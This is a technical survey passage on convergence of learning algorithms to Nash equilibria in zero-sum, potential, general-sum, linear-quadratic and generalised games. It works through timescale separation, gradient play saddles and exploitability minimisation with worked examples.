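If the temperature $\tau$ falls to zero, the value estimates converge to the true values with probability 1, and a weighted average of each player's past policies becomes an equilibrium policy. If $\tau$ stops at a positive level, the remaining error is proportional to that level. The theorem gives no rate, and one would probably be hard to obtain because the temperature can fall extremely slowly. In a simulation with five states and $\gamma=0.6$, the temperature starts at 0.07, is still 0.066 after a million visits, and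 would need about $e^{1360}$ visits to reach 0.01. The estimates approached the equilibrium values in these runs, but a small, nearly constant temperature would explain that as well as one falling to zero.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, obtained explicit bounds by going back to nested loops. In the inner loop, $v$ stays fixed for $K$ steps of play while each player moves its stored policy a little towards the softmax of its estimates:

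$$\pi\leftarrow\pi+\beta\,\big(\mathrm{softmax}(\hat Q/\tau)-\pi\big).$$

The policy learns more slowly than $\hat Q$, but only by a constant factor. The outer loop then sets $v(s)$ to the average of $\hat Q(s,a)$ under the policy, which is one approximate round of Shapley's iteration. After $T$ rounds with a constant step size $\alpha$ for $\hat Q$, and $\beta=c\alpha$, the expected exploitability of the final policies is at most of order

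$$T\Big(\frac{1+\gamma}{2}\Big)^{T-1}+\sqrt K\Big(1-\frac{c\alpha}{2}\Big)^{K/2}+\sqrt\alpha+\frac{\tau\log A}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors and constants, some of which depend on $\tau$. The terms come from stopping value iteration early, stopping the inner loop early, sampling noise, and the softmax itself. The first three fall below $\epsilon$ after about $\epsilon^{-2}$ steps of play, or $\epsilon^{-1}$ in a matrix game.

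The last term does not shrink with more play. With two actions and $\gamma=0.9$, it is about $69\tau$, so reducing it to 0.1 requires $\tau\approx0.0014$. At that temperature, the softmax picks an action whose estimated value is 0.1 lower than the other's about once in $10^{30}$ draws, so a player can hardly correct a mistaken estimate of that action's value. The $\epsilon^{-2}$ rate therefore describes convergence to a smoothed equilibrium.

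Later work confirms that the Nash equilibrium itself is harder to reach. *The Harder Path* (2026) considers zero-sum games in which players see only their own payoffs and follow uncoupled rules, which ignore the opponent's actions and payoffs. If the policies themselves must converge, exploitability cannot fall faster than $T^{-1/4}$, whereas averaged policies can achieve $T^{-1/2}$. The lower bound rules out reaching an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium in $\epsilon^{-1}$ steps in general. It also means that Zhang's rate of $t^{-1/4}$ for Markov games has the best possible exponent, since a matrix game is a Markov game with one state.

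All these methods need play to keep reaching every state, but the exact requirements differ, as the two example games show.

| Method | What it requires | Original game (A and B alternate) | Changed game (Row can stay at A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sayin and colleagues, $\tau\to0$ | Every state stays reachable whatever the players do | Yes | No |
| Sayin and colleagues, $\tau$ stays positive | Some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other | Yes | Yes |
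| Wei and colleagues, sampled payoffs | Bounded travel times under every pair of stationary policies | Yes | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Some pair of policies reaches all states without a fixed rhythm | No | Yes |

The original game fails the last condition only because play returns to A exactly every second step, and adding a small chance of staying in the current state would fix this. *Learning In Zero-sum Markov Games* also requires only that one suitable policy exist, and the players need not know it. It replaces the softmax with smoothing by Tsallis entropy, a generalisation of ordinary entropy that can make players try poor actions more often.

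*Two-Timescale Q-Learning with Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) replaces the tables with parameterised functions to handle large state spaces. Each player has fast weights $w$, which follow a stochastic gradient to estimate its action values, and slow weights $\theta$, which determine its policy and follow $\theta\leftarrow(1-\beta)\theta+\beta w$. Frozen copies of both sets of weights take the place of $v$ and change only in the outer loop, like the target networks that stabilise deep Q-learning. When the estimates are linear in the weights, the last iterate reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium after a polynomial number of samples, under assumptions on the features and the game. The guarantee does not extend to neural networks.

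### Potential games reverse the order

A Markov potential game has a single function $\Phi(s,\pi)$ of all players' policies such that, if one player changes its policy, its own value changes by exactly as much as $\Phi$ does. The simplest case is a game in which all players receive the same reward.

Maheshwari, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Independent and Decentralized Learning in Markov Potential Games*, update value estimates on a faster timescale than policies. Each player updates $\hat Q$ from its own rewards, with enough exploration to keep every estimate current. It then moves its policy a small step towards the action it estimates to be best in the current state if everyone follows the current policies afterwards. With probability 1, the policies converge to the set of Nash equilibria.

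The order is different because the two proofs measure progress differently. In a zero-sum game, progress comes from Shapley's contraction, which requires the players to nearly solve each state's matrix game before the values move. In a potential game, progress is a rise in $\Phi$. A player can be sure of raising $\Phi$ only if it knows what its actions are worth against the others' current policies, so the estimates must catch up before the policies move. Maheshwari and colleagues show that in the limit of small steps $\Phi$ then rises at a rate of at least a constant times the exploitability, so it stops rising only at an equilibrium.

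Shapley's iteration also has no direct counterpart in potential games. Suppose two players share a reward of 2 if both choose their first action, 1 if both choose their second, and 0 otherwise. Both matching choices are equilibria, but their rewards differ, so the game has no single value to pass back to earlier states. Because there is more than one equilibrium, learners may settle on the one with reward 1. The theorem does not rule this out, and it gives no convergence rate.

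There are alternatives to the reversed order. In *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022) prove that an optimistic method like the one Wei and colleagues use finds $\epsilon$-Nash equilibria in both zero-sum games and games with a shared reward, even if the players don't know which kind of game they are in. *Actor-dual-critic Dynamics For Zero-sum And Identical-interest Stochastic Games* (2026) extends this to players who see only their own payoffs, with convergence to approximate equilibria.

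### A linear rate by switching between methods

A slow critic's value estimates retain errors from early steps, when the policies were poor. *Can We Find Nash Equilibria at a Linear Rate in Markov Games?* (Song, Lee and Yang, 2023) avoids this by combining two optimistic methods. The "slow" method averages past value estimates and converges from any start, with an error of order $\log T/T$. The "fast" method uses the exact values of the current policies. It converges geometrically once the policies are close enough to equilibrium, but may move away from equilibrium if it starts too far from it.

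The players cannot tell when they are close enough to an equilibrium for the fast method to converge, so they alternate between the slow and fast methods. Round $k$ runs the slow method for $2^k$ steps and then the fast method for $4^k$ steps, with each phase starting where the previous one ended. In early rounds the fast phase may undo the slow phase's progress. Later, the slow phase ends so near an equilibrium that the fast phase always converges. The slow phase can still increase the distance to equilibrium, but by at most a constant factor per step, and it is much shorter than the fast phase. For example, if each slow step multiplied the squared distance by at most 10 and each fast step cut it by 0.1%, every round from round 12 on, with at least 4,096 slow steps and about 17 million fast ones, would reduce the distance.

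Song and colleagues prove that the squared distance to equilibrium falls geometrically after an initial period, the first such result for Nash equilibria of these games. The initial period may be extremely long. For two states, two actions each and $\gamma=0.9$, the bound on its length is at least of order $10^{24}$ steps with the largest step sizes the theorem allows. Each player must also know the exact average rewards and transitions under the opponent's current policy, so the result applies to computing an equilibrium rather than learning one from play.

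### Whether the players need different speeds

Plain GDA with equal learning rates fails in zero-sum games such as matching pennies, where it keeps cycling. This failure is specific to the algorithm and the class of games. In Markov potential games, Ding and colleagues prove that plain policy gradient ascent works when every player uses the same step size, because all the players are ascending the same potential function.

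The zero-sum proof of Daskalakis and colleagues relies on unequal learning speeds to handle both cycling and non-convexity. Symmetric methods handle the two separately. They address cycling through optimism, which anticipates the next gradient, or smoothing, which makes best responses change gradually. The slow critic handles the non-convexity, because the players only ever face bilinear games. In exchange, each player must maintain value estimates for every state, and the methods that learn from play also need some way to reach all the states.

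The critic may not always need to be slow. Anagnostides and colleagues need no slow critic when a single player controls the transitions, as Row does in the changed game. The fast method of Song and colleagues also has no slow critic, and it converges at equal speeds near an equilibrium. Whether it converges from every starting point is still open.

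## General-sum games, where gradient play can miss the equilibrium

In most of the games so far, a single function linked the players, either a payoff that one side raises and the other lowers or a potential that all of them increase. In a general-sum game, each player follows the gradient of its own payoff, and the players can move away from an equilibrium even when they start very close to it. Changing their learning rates may not help.

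### A saddle at every learning-rate ratio

Let one player choose a number $x$ and the other a number $y$, with payoffs

$$u_1 = -\tfrac12 x^2 + 2xy, \qquad u_2 = -\tfrac12 y^2 + 2xy .$$

Each payoff is strictly concave in the player's own variable, so each player has a single best response, $x=2y$ for the first and $y=2x$ for the second. Both equations hold only at $(0,0)$, so that is the only Nash equilibrium.

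Suppose both players follow their own gradients simultaneously, which researchers call gradient play. Write $r=\eta_y/\eta_x$ again. For small steps, with time in units of $1/\eta_x$ steps,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\begin{pmatrix}x\\y\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&2\\2r&-r\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x\\y\end{pmatrix}.$$

The determinant is $r-4r=-3r$, which is negative for every ratio, so the two-by-two matrix has one positive and one negative eigenvalue and the origin is a saddle. The players converge to it only if they start on one line, and otherwise they eventually move away.

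With both step sizes at 0.01, each step shrinks $x-y$ by 3% and increases $x+y$ by 1%. Players who start at $(0.1,-0.09)$ are at $(0.018,0.009)$ after 100 steps and seem to be converging, but after 500 steps they are at $(0.72,0.72)$. They escape faster when the second player learns faster. The rate of escape is 1 at equal speeds, 2.9 at a ratio of 100, and approaches 3 as the ratio grows. In that limit, $y$ stays at its best response $2x$, so the first player's gradient is $-x+4x=3x$, which points away from the equilibrium.

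This does not hurt the players, since both earn $1.5x^2$ when $x=y$. If $x$ and $y$ had to stay between $-1$ and $1$, play would end at $(1,1)$ or $(-1,-1)$, which would also be equilibria. Other games have no second equilibrium for play to move to.

The same calculation works for any two players with one parameter each. At an equilibrium, let $-a$ and $-d$ be the second derivatives of the players' payoffs in their own variables, with $a,d>0$, and let $b$ and $c$ be the mixed second derivatives of $u_1$ and $u_2$. The matrix becomes

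$$\begin{pmatrix}-a&b\\rc&-rd\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{trace}=-(a+rd),\qquad \text{determinant}=r(ad-bc).$$

The trace is always negative, and $r$ does not affect the sign of the determinant. At every ratio, the equilibrium therefore attracts the players if $ad>bc$ and repels them if $ad<bc$. The earlier example with a threshold of 2 was different because the minimiser's payoff was not concave in its own variable, so the trace could change sign. In a zero-sum game, $b$ and $c$ have opposite signs, so $ad-bc$ is positive and this kind of saddle cannot occur.

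The ratio can matter again once a player has several parameters. Let the first player control $x_1$ and $x_2$, with

$$u_1=-\tfrac12x_1^2-2x_2^2+x_1y+3x_2y,\qquad u_2=-\tfrac12y^2-5x_1y+5x_2y .$$

Each player's payoff is still strictly concave in that player's own parameters, and the origin is still the only equilibrium. The characteristic polynomial is $\lambda^3+(5+r)\lambda^2+(4-5r)\lambda+9r$, and all its roots have negative real parts exactly when $(5+r)(4-5r)>9r$, or $r<\sqrt{13}-3\approx0.61$. At equal speeds the players spiral outwards. They converge if the second player learns half as fast as the first, but never if the second player learns faster. The players would need the second derivatives at the equilibrium to know which of them should be slower.

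The determinant argument still works in some larger games. Changing the players' step sizes multiplies the determinant by a positive number, so an equilibrium with an odd number of unstable directions stays unstable at every step-size ratio. The three-parameter game has two unstable directions when the step sizes are equal, which is why changing the ratio could remove them.

### Linear-quadratic games

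These examples are artificial, and saddles might be rare in games with real dynamics. Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, looked for them in a standard model from control engineering. The state is a vector $z$ that all players push at once:

$$z(t+1)=Az(t)+\sum_iB_iu_i(t),\qquad u_i(t)=-K_iz(t).$$

The entries of the matrix $K_i$ are player $i$'s policy parameters. Each player minimises its expected total of $z^\top Q_iz+u_i^\top R_iu_i$ over an infinite horizon, where $Q_i$ penalises states away from zero and $R_i$ penalises effort. Only the starting state is random. This expected total is not convex in $K_i$, and it is infinite if the players' policies together let the state grow without limit.

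With a single player, policy gradient still converges to the best policy. With several, the gradient of player $i$'s cost is

$$2\,(R_iK_i-B_i^\top P_i\bar A)\,\Sigma_K ,$$

where $\bar A=A-\sum_jB_jK_j$, the matrix $P_i$ gives player $i$'s future cost $z^\top P_iz$ from state $z$, and $\Sigma_K$ is the expected sum of $zz^\top$ over time. If the starting state varies in every direction, $\Sigma_K$ is invertible, so the gradient can be zero only where the first factor is zero. That is exactly the condition for a best response. The points where all the gradients vanish are therefore the Nash equilibria and nothing else.

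Mazumdar and colleagues then show that players can fail to reach an equilibrium even when it is unique. If the equilibrium is a saddle of the gradient dynamics, the nearby starting points from which play converges to it form a lower-dimensional surface with zero volume, like the line $x=-y$ in the opening game. A small gradient step is invertible near the equilibrium, so the set of starting points from which play reaches the surface later also has zero volume. Players who start at a random nearby point therefore miss the equilibrium with probability 1.

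To see how often this happens, Mazumdar and colleagues generated random games with two players, a two-dimensional state and one control number per player, giving four policy parameters in all. The first player cares mostly about the second coordinate of the state, while the second player puts more weight on the first. For each setting of the other constants, they drew 1,000 matrices $A$ with entries between 0 and 1, computed an equilibrium, and checked the eigenvalues there. Between 0% and 25% of the games had a saddle equilibrium. When the second player's control acted directly only on the second coordinate, the share was at least 5% at every setting they tried. However, they also report finding no saddles over a range that includes one of these settings, which contradicts that result. The share depends on how they built the random games and is not an estimate for games that arise in practice.

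In two of the saddle games, policy gradient with a step size of 0.05 started within 0.25 of the equilibrium, moved away and settled into a cycle. In each game, different starting points led to the same cycle. In the first game the most unstable eigenvalue has size 0.21, so a small deviation doubles about every 66 steps. Smaller steps only slow this down. Averaging the policies over time, which works in matching pennies, did not recover the equilibrium.

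Both players used the same step size in these runs, and both games have two unstable directions. Mazumdar and colleagues state their theorem for players with different step sizes, but its condition uses the eigenvalues for equal step sizes. The three-parameter game above meets that condition and still converges when the second player learns slowly enough. It is therefore an open question whether some ratio of step sizes would stabilise their two games.

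Learning rules other than gradient play can have the same problem. In *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (2026), one such rule keeps oscillating when the equilibrium is unique but unstable.

### Natural policy gradient over a finite horizon

Hambly, Xu and Yang (2023), in *Policy Gradient Methods Find the Nash Equilibrium*, proved global convergence in a modified version of this model. Play lasts $T$ steps, random noise disturbs the state at each one, and every player has a separate matrix $K^i_t$ for each time step. They assume that the equilibrium is unique. All players update simultaneously by natural policy gradient, which rescales the gradient by the inverse of $\Sigma_t$, the expected value of $zz^\top$ at time $t$:

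$$K^i_t\leftarrow K^i_t-\eta\,\nabla_{K^i_t}C^i\,\Sigma_t^{-1}.$$

Here $C^i$ is player $i$'s total cost. The proof measures error by how much higher each player's cost would be under its current policy than at equilibrium if all the others played their equilibrium policies. The sum of these gaps over players shrinks by a fraction $\hat\alpha\eta$ per step, so the number of steps needed grows only with $\log(1/\epsilon)$. The constant $\hat\alpha$, which the theorem requires to be positive, is the progress a player would make alone minus a term for interference from the others. The interference term grows with $(N-1)^2$ for $N$ players, with $T^2$, and with the fourth power of how strongly the controls move the state.

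Hambly and colleagues read this requirement as a minimum level of noise, which helps the players escape from traps. With exact gradients, however, noise cannot work in this way. The factor $\Sigma_t^{-1}$ cancels the only part of the gradient that depends on it, and the update becomes

$$K^i_t\leftarrow K^i_t-2\eta\Big(R^i_tK^i_t-(B^i_t)^\top P_{t+1,i}\big(A_t-\textstyle\sum_jB^j_tK^j_t\big)\Big),$$

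where $P_{t+1,i}$ depends on the costs, the dynamics and the policies but not on the noise. Two runs with the same start and step size pass through the same policies, however noisy the system is.

A one-step game confirms this. Each of two players wants its own coordinate of the state to be zero, but its control moves the other's coordinate twice as far as its own. A player who corrects its own error $e_1$ therefore changes the other's error $e_2$ by twice as much. Each round of updates multiplies the difference $e_1-e_2$ by $1+2\eta$. The errors grow from almost every starting point, at any noise level, even with small penalties on effort. This game is the opening example with the sign of one variable reversed, so changing the learning-rate ratio does not help either.

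In such cases the theorem requires weak interference between players. The two numerical examples that Hambly and colleagues give for their condition have horizons of one or two steps and controls that move each coordinate by at most 0.05 per unit. The condition also holds in large populations where each player's influence on the state shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. It is sufficient but not necessary. In Hambly and colleagues' experiments, natural policy gradient also converged in a game with less noise than the theorem requires and, with suitable starting policies and step sizes, in a finite-horizon version of the set-up of Mazumdar and colleagues.

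For deterministic infinite-horizon games, *A Policy Iteration Algorithm for N-player General-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2024) warns that natural policy gradient may still fail unless the starting point and step size are chosen carefully. *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* (2026) instead restricts each player's policy to respond only to that player's own state. According to the summary in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026), gradient play then converges geometrically to an exact or approximate equilibrium, depending on how symmetric the players' interactions are.

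### Recognising an equilibrium

In linear-quadratic games, as in games with finitely many states and actions, the players are at an equilibrium if none of them can improve by following its own gradient. Earlier work had established this for ordinary Markov games. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) extends the result to a class wider than the convex Markov games of Gemp and colleagues. In this class, a player's utility can be any smooth function that is jointly concave in the occupancy measures of all the players. For example, a group of robots could share the goal of making their combined visits match a target pattern over an area.

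Their main tool is again gradient domination, which they prove for each player separately. A player's gain from switching alone is at most a mismatch coefficient $C_{\mathcal G}$ times the largest first-order gain computed from its own gradient. The coefficient here compares visits under a best response with visits under the current policy. The proof first uses concavity to bound the gain by a linear function of the occupancy measures. The derivatives of the utility then act as fixed rewards in an ordinary single-player problem, where gradient domination holds.

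A joint policy is first-order stationary if no player can move in an allowed direction that raises its own payoff to first order. By gradient domination, no player can gain by changing its own part of such a policy, so the policy is a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, every Nash equilibrium is first-order stationary. More generally, if the players' largest first-order gains add up to at most $\epsilon$, the policy is a $C_{\mathcal G}\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium. With $\gamma=0.9$ and two equally likely starting states, $C_{\mathcal G}$ is at most 20, so first-order gains totalling at most 0.005 guarantee a 0.1-Nash equilibrium.

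The equivalence also gives a short proof that equilibria exist. Let $v(\pi)$ collect all the players' gradients. One projected step of gradient play, $\pi\mapsto\mathcal P(\pi+\eta v(\pi))$, is a continuous map from the set of joint policies to itself, so it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. The fixed points are exactly the first-order stationary policies.

However, repeating the map need not lead to the fixed point, as the opening game shows. Players at the origin could confirm from their gradients that they are at the equilibrium, but players slightly off it move away. The difficulty is therefore in reaching an equilibrium, which is PPAD-hard in general, rather than in recognising one. Barakat and colleagues prove convergence of their gradient method only for potential games.

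### What holds near an equilibrium

Some equilibria do attract gradient play. Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to Nash Equilibria in General Stochastic Games*, study which ones, for any finite number of players who all use the same step-size schedule. They call an equilibrium $\pi^*$ second-order stationary if it meets a condition on the derivatives of the gradients, which implies that for some $\mu>0$

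$$\langle v(\pi),\,\pi-\pi^*\rangle\le-\mu\,\|\pi-\pi^*\|^2$$

for every joint policy $\pi$ close to $\pi^*$. The players' combined gradient then always pulls them back.

If play starts close enough to such an equilibrium and the first steps are small enough, it converges to the equilibrium with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The probability cannot be exactly 1, because noisy gradients can push the players out of the region of attraction. With exact gradients and a constant step size, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks geometrically. With unbiased gradient estimates of bounded variance, the expected squared distance falls as $1/n$ after $n$ episodes. With REINFORCE and a little exploration, it falls as $1/\sqrt n$, so getting ten times closer takes 10,000 times as many episodes. These rates hold for the last iterate.

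Only equilibria in which each player has a single best action in every state can satisfy this condition. If a player mixes two actions in some state at equilibrium, both must be equally good against the others' policies, so the player can shift probability from one to the other without changing its payoff. Along that shift the left side of the inequality is zero and the right side is negative, so the inequality fails. Giannou and colleagues found it hard to construct any other example, and this argument shows that none exists. The theory therefore doesn't cover matching pennies or any other game whose equilibria are all mixed.

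For these deterministic equilibria they prove a stronger result, with a small change to the algorithm. Each player keeps a running total of its raw gradient steps and projects only a copy of it to obtain the policy. Near the equilibrium, the gradients keep pushing the total further outside the set of valid probabilities. After finitely many steps, no plausible noise can bring it back, and the policy stays exactly at the equilibrium.

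Each player's own gradient points towards such an equilibrium, so it attracts nearby play at every learning-rate ratio. The ratio can still determine which equilibrium the players reach. In the earlier game, two players share a reward of 2 if both choose their first action, 1 if both choose their second, and 0 otherwise. If $p$ and $q$ are their probabilities of choosing the first action, their gradients are $3q-1$ and $3p-1$. The mixed equilibrium $p=q=\tfrac13$ is a saddle at every ratio, and both matching choices attract nearby play. Starting from $p=0.2$ and $q=0.5$, players with equal learning rates end up with the reward of 2. If the second player learns four times as fast, it switches to its second action, the better reply to $p=0.2$, before the first player has moved far, and they end up with the reward of 1.

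### Guarantees in the limit

A method for general-sum games needs something other than each player's own gradient if it is to work from any start. Prasad, Prashanth and Bhatnagar (2015), in *Two-Timescale Algorithms for Learning Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Stochastic Games*, replace the separate payoffs with one objective for all players, as methods with deviation parameters also do. They minimise

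$$\sum_i\sum_s\Big(v_i(s)-\sum_a\pi_i(a\mid s)\,Q_i(s,a)\Big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad Q_i(s,a)\le v_i(s)$$

for every player $i$, state $s$ and action $a$, where $v_i$ is a table of values and $Q_i$ follows from $v_i$ and the other players' policies. The constraints make $v_i(s)$ at least as large as the value of the best action. The objective can therefore reach zero only if every player uses nothing but best actions, which is a Nash equilibrium.

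The equilibria of a game can be written as the global minima of an optimisation problem. In two-player zero-sum games, every local minimum of this problem is global, so steepest descent is enough. In general-sum games, steepest descent can stop at a local minimum that is not an equilibrium. Prasad and colleagues derive a different descent direction that avoids such points.

Their online algorithm, ON-SGSP, updates value estimates on a fast timescale and policies on a slow one. Maheshwari and colleagues use the same order, while the slow-critic methods for zero-sum games reverse it. No player has to learn more slowly than another. The fast value updates let each policy step use nearly correct values, and the special direction deals with the local minima.

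The convergence proof in Prasad, Prashanth and Bhatnagar (2014), *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Learning Nash Equilibria in N-player General-Sum Games*, treats the policies as following a differential equation whose stable limit points are the stationary Nash equilibria. It assumes that play keeps returning to every state whatever policies the players use, which again rules out the changed two-state game. Prasad and colleagues suggest restarting play from a random state when this assumption fails. Each player must also observe the others' actions and rewards, though not their policies. The proof shows convergence only in the limit and doesn't bound the number of steps, so it does not conflict with the hardness of computing equilibria.

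Prasad and colleagues tested ON-SGSP on a one-state game with one pure and one mixed equilibrium. It always converged, while two older Q-learning methods failed in a significant number of runs. In a two-player game with 810,000 states, ON-SGSP needed about 21 updates per state, or roughly 17 million in all.

Chen and Li (2022), in *Decentralized Policy Gradient for Nash Equilibria Learning of General-sum Stochastic Games*, require less information. Each player sees only the states and its own rewards, and the players need not agree on learning rates beforehand. Their method runs a variant of extragradient in an inner loop, and a weighted average of each player's possible gain over the run tends to zero if the Minty condition has a solution. The opening game has no such solution, because the only candidate is the origin, where the Minty expression is $x^2-4xy+y^2$, which is negative whenever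 $x=y\neq0$. Plain extragradient also diverges in this game, because each step along the line $x=y$ multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by $1+\eta+\eta^2$.

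## Adding a deviation player to minimise exploitability

Players who each follow only their own payoff can move away from a game's only equilibrium. Exploitability is zero exactly at an equilibrium, so all players can reduce it as a common objective. Evaluating it requires a best response for every player, so the deviation design trains these best responses alongside the policies, as a second set of parameters.

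### Exploitability as a minimax problem

Let $a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ hold the players' policies and $b=(b_1,\dots,b_n)$ one alternative policy for each player, and write $a_{-i}$ for everyone's policies except player $i$'s. The cumulative regret is

$$\psi(a,b)=\sum_i\big[u_i(b_i,a_{-i})-u_i(a)\big],$$

the total gain if each player in turn switches to its alternative while the others stay put. Hukukane Nikaido and Kazuo Isoda introduced this function in 1955. The alternatives never meet one another, because player $i$'s term contains $b_i$ and no other part of $b$. Maximising each term separately is then the same as maximising the sum, so the exploitability is

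$$\varphi(a)=\sum_i\max_{b_i}\big[u_i(b_i,a_{-i})-u_i(a)\big]=\max_b\,\psi(a,b).$$

Finding an equilibrium of any game thus becomes the problem $\min_a\max_b\psi(a,b)$, in which the policies $a$ descend and the deviations $b$ ascend. Goktas and Greenwald (2022) used this formulation in *Exploitability Minimization in Games and Beyond* to develop algorithms with convergence rates.

In a zero-sum game with payoff $V(x,y)$, where $x$ minimises and $y$ maximises, the two terms $-V(x,y)$ and $+V(x,y)$ cancel and leave

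$$\psi=V(x,b_y)-V(b_x,y).$$

This splits into two problems, $x$ against $b_y$ and $y$ against $b_x$. If the deviations learn fast, both real policies are slow players, so one run replaces the two runs with swapped speeds that Daskalakis and colleagues need. In matching pennies at a ratio of 100, $x$ and $y$ both end up oscillating within about 0.1 of zero, so the exploitability $|x|+|y|$ stays below about 0.2. When Row itself was the fast player, the exploitability kept returning to about 1.

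### A general-sum game that needs a ratio above 3

The game in which gradient play has a saddle at every learning-rate ratio had payoffs

$$u_1=-\tfrac12x^2+2xy,\qquad u_2=-\tfrac12y^2+2xy .$$

Its cumulative regret is

$$\psi=\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac12y^2-4xy+2b_xy-\tfrac12b_x^2+2b_yx-\tfrac12b_y^2 .$$

The best deviations are $b_x=2y$ and $b_y=2x$, and substituting them gives

$$\varphi(x,y)=\tfrac12(x-2y)^2+\tfrac12(y-2x)^2 .$$

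This is a convex bowl with its minimum at the equilibrium $(0,0)$, so gradient descent on it converges from every start. The first player's step shows what has changed:

$$-\frac{\partial\psi}{\partial x}=(2y-x)+2(y-b_y).$$

The first bracket is the player's own payoff gradient, which is all that gradient play uses. The second moves $x$ to reduce the other player's incentive to deviate. On the line $x=y$, the first bracket pushes outwards with strength $x$. If $b_y$ has reached its best value $2x$, the second pulls inwards with strength $2x$, so the net push is inwards. If $b_y$ is still at zero, the second also pushes outwards.

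How fast the deviations must learn follows from the sums $s=x+y$ and $c=b_x+b_y$. For small steps, with $r$ the deviations' step size divided by the policies' and time in units of $1/\eta_x$ steps,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\begin{pmatrix}s\\c\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&-2\\2r&-r\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}s\\c\end{pmatrix}.$$

The trace is $3-r$ and the determinant is $-3r+4r=r$. Since the determinant is always positive, the sums settle at zero only if $r>3$. The differences $x-y$ and $b_x-b_y$ settle at zero for any ratio $r$, because their matrix has trace $-(5+r)$ and determinant $9r$. The table gives the long-run behaviour of the sums when the policies use a step size of 0.01.

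| Ratio $r$ | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 1 | doubles about every 70 steps |
| 2 | doubles about every 137 steps |
| 4 | halves about every 144 steps |
| 9 | halves about every 23 steps |
| 100 | halves about every 66 steps |
| Exact best responses | halves about every 69 steps |

More timescale separation is not always better. At a ratio of 9, the policies approach equilibrium three times as fast as they would against exact best responses, because the deviations' lag damps the motion as strongly as it can without making it oscillate.

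Each player's update requires the other player's payoff, so this method is for computing equilibria with access to the whole game, not for players who learn independently.

### A local minimum that is not an equilibrium

Exploitability was convex in that game, which is a matter of luck. Take instead

$$u_1=-\tfrac12\big(x-g(y)\big)^2,\qquad u_2=-\tfrac12(y-x)^2,\qquad g(y)=4y-y^3-3 .$$

Each player's payoff is strictly concave in that player's own variable. The first player's payoff is highest at $x=g(y)$ and the second's at $y=x$, so an equilibrium needs $y=g(y)$, or equivalently $y^3-3y+3=0$, whose only real solution is $y\approx-2.10$.

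The exploitability is $\frac12(x-g(y))^2+\frac12(y-x)^2$. For fixed $y$ the best $x$ lies halfway between $y$ and $g(y)$, which leaves

$$\tfrac14\,(y^3-3y+3)^2 .$$

The cubic in the bracket has a local minimum at $y=1$, where it equals 1. The exploitability therefore has a local minimum of $\frac14$ at $(\frac12,1)$, where either player could gain $\frac18$ by deviating alone. The line $y=-1$ separates this point from the equilibrium, and the exploitability is at least 6.25 everywhere on it. A run that starts at $(0,0)$ has an initial exploitability of 4.5, so if every step lowers the exploitability, the run can never cross this line and ends at $(\frac12,1)$.

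No learning-rate ratio helps here, because the point $(\frac12,1)$ attracts nearby play in the linearised dynamics of $x$, $y$ and their deviations, however fast the deviations learn.

Gradient play, however, solves this game. With small equal steps, $y$ moves like a ball rolling with friction over a landscape with slope $y^3-3y+3$. This landscape has only one valley, so $y$ settles at the equilibrium from every starting point. Descending exploitability therefore fixes the problem at the saddle in the first game but introduces a trap in the second. Some such traps have to exist, since computing an equilibrium is PPAD-hard and a method that always reached zero exploitability in polynomial time would solve that problem.

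Marrinan, Shanbhag and Yousefian (2025), in *On the Sampling-based Computation of Nash Equilibria under Uncertainty*, use an older condition that rules the traps out. Let $b$ be the players' best responses to $a$, with a small penalty for distance from $a$. A stationary point $a$ of the exploitability with the same penalty is an equilibrium if

$$\Big\langle\sum_i\big[\nabla u_i(b_i,a_{-i})-\nabla u_i(a)\big],\;a-b\Big\rangle>0,$$

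where each gradient covers all players' variables. The condition ensures that moving every player slightly towards its best response lowers the objective, so a point that is not an equilibrium cannot be stationary. At $(\frac12,1)$ the two players' contributions to the sum are equal and opposite, and the expression is exactly zero. Checking the condition in advance means knowing the best responses everywhere, which is seldom possible.

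### Players who limit one another's choices

Exploitability also applies to pseudo-games, in which one player's action can restrict what the others may do. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu introduced the pseudo-game in 1954 as an "abstract economy". Each player $i$ has a set $X_i(a_{-i})$ of feasible actions that depends on the other players' actions $a_{-i}$. A generalised Nash equilibrium (GNE) is a feasible profile from which no player can gain by switching to another feasible action.

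Suppose two firms send traffic $a_1,a_2\ge0$ over a link of capacity 1, with profits

$$u_1=a_1(2-a_1),\qquad u_2=a_2(1.6-a_2).$$

On its own, the first firm would send 1 and the second would send 0.8, which together exceed the capacity. If the second firm sends 0.4, the first can send at most 0.6, and it does so because it wants to send more. For the same reason, the second firm sends 0.4 if the first sends 0.6. The pair $(0.6,0.4)$ is therefore a GNE, but so is every other split that uses the whole link and gives the first firm at least 0.2. Below 0.2, the second firm would have more than the 0.8 it wants.

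GNE problems typically have multiple solutions. Jordan, Lin and Zampetakis (2022) point out in *First-Order Algorithms for Nonlinear Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* that a standard condition for a unique equilibrium in ordinary games does not even make the set of GNEs connected. The two firms' payoffs satisfy that condition, but their game still has a continuum of equilibria.

The regret identity carries over if the maximum runs over feasible deviations, and *Topology of the Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problem* (2025) proves that a feasible profile has zero exploitability exactly when it is an equilibrium. However, the set of allowed deviations now depends on $a$, and standard minimax methods need a fixed set. At $(0.5,0.3)$, for instance, the first firm alone could go up to 0.7, or the second alone up to 0.5, but the two deviations together would overload the link.

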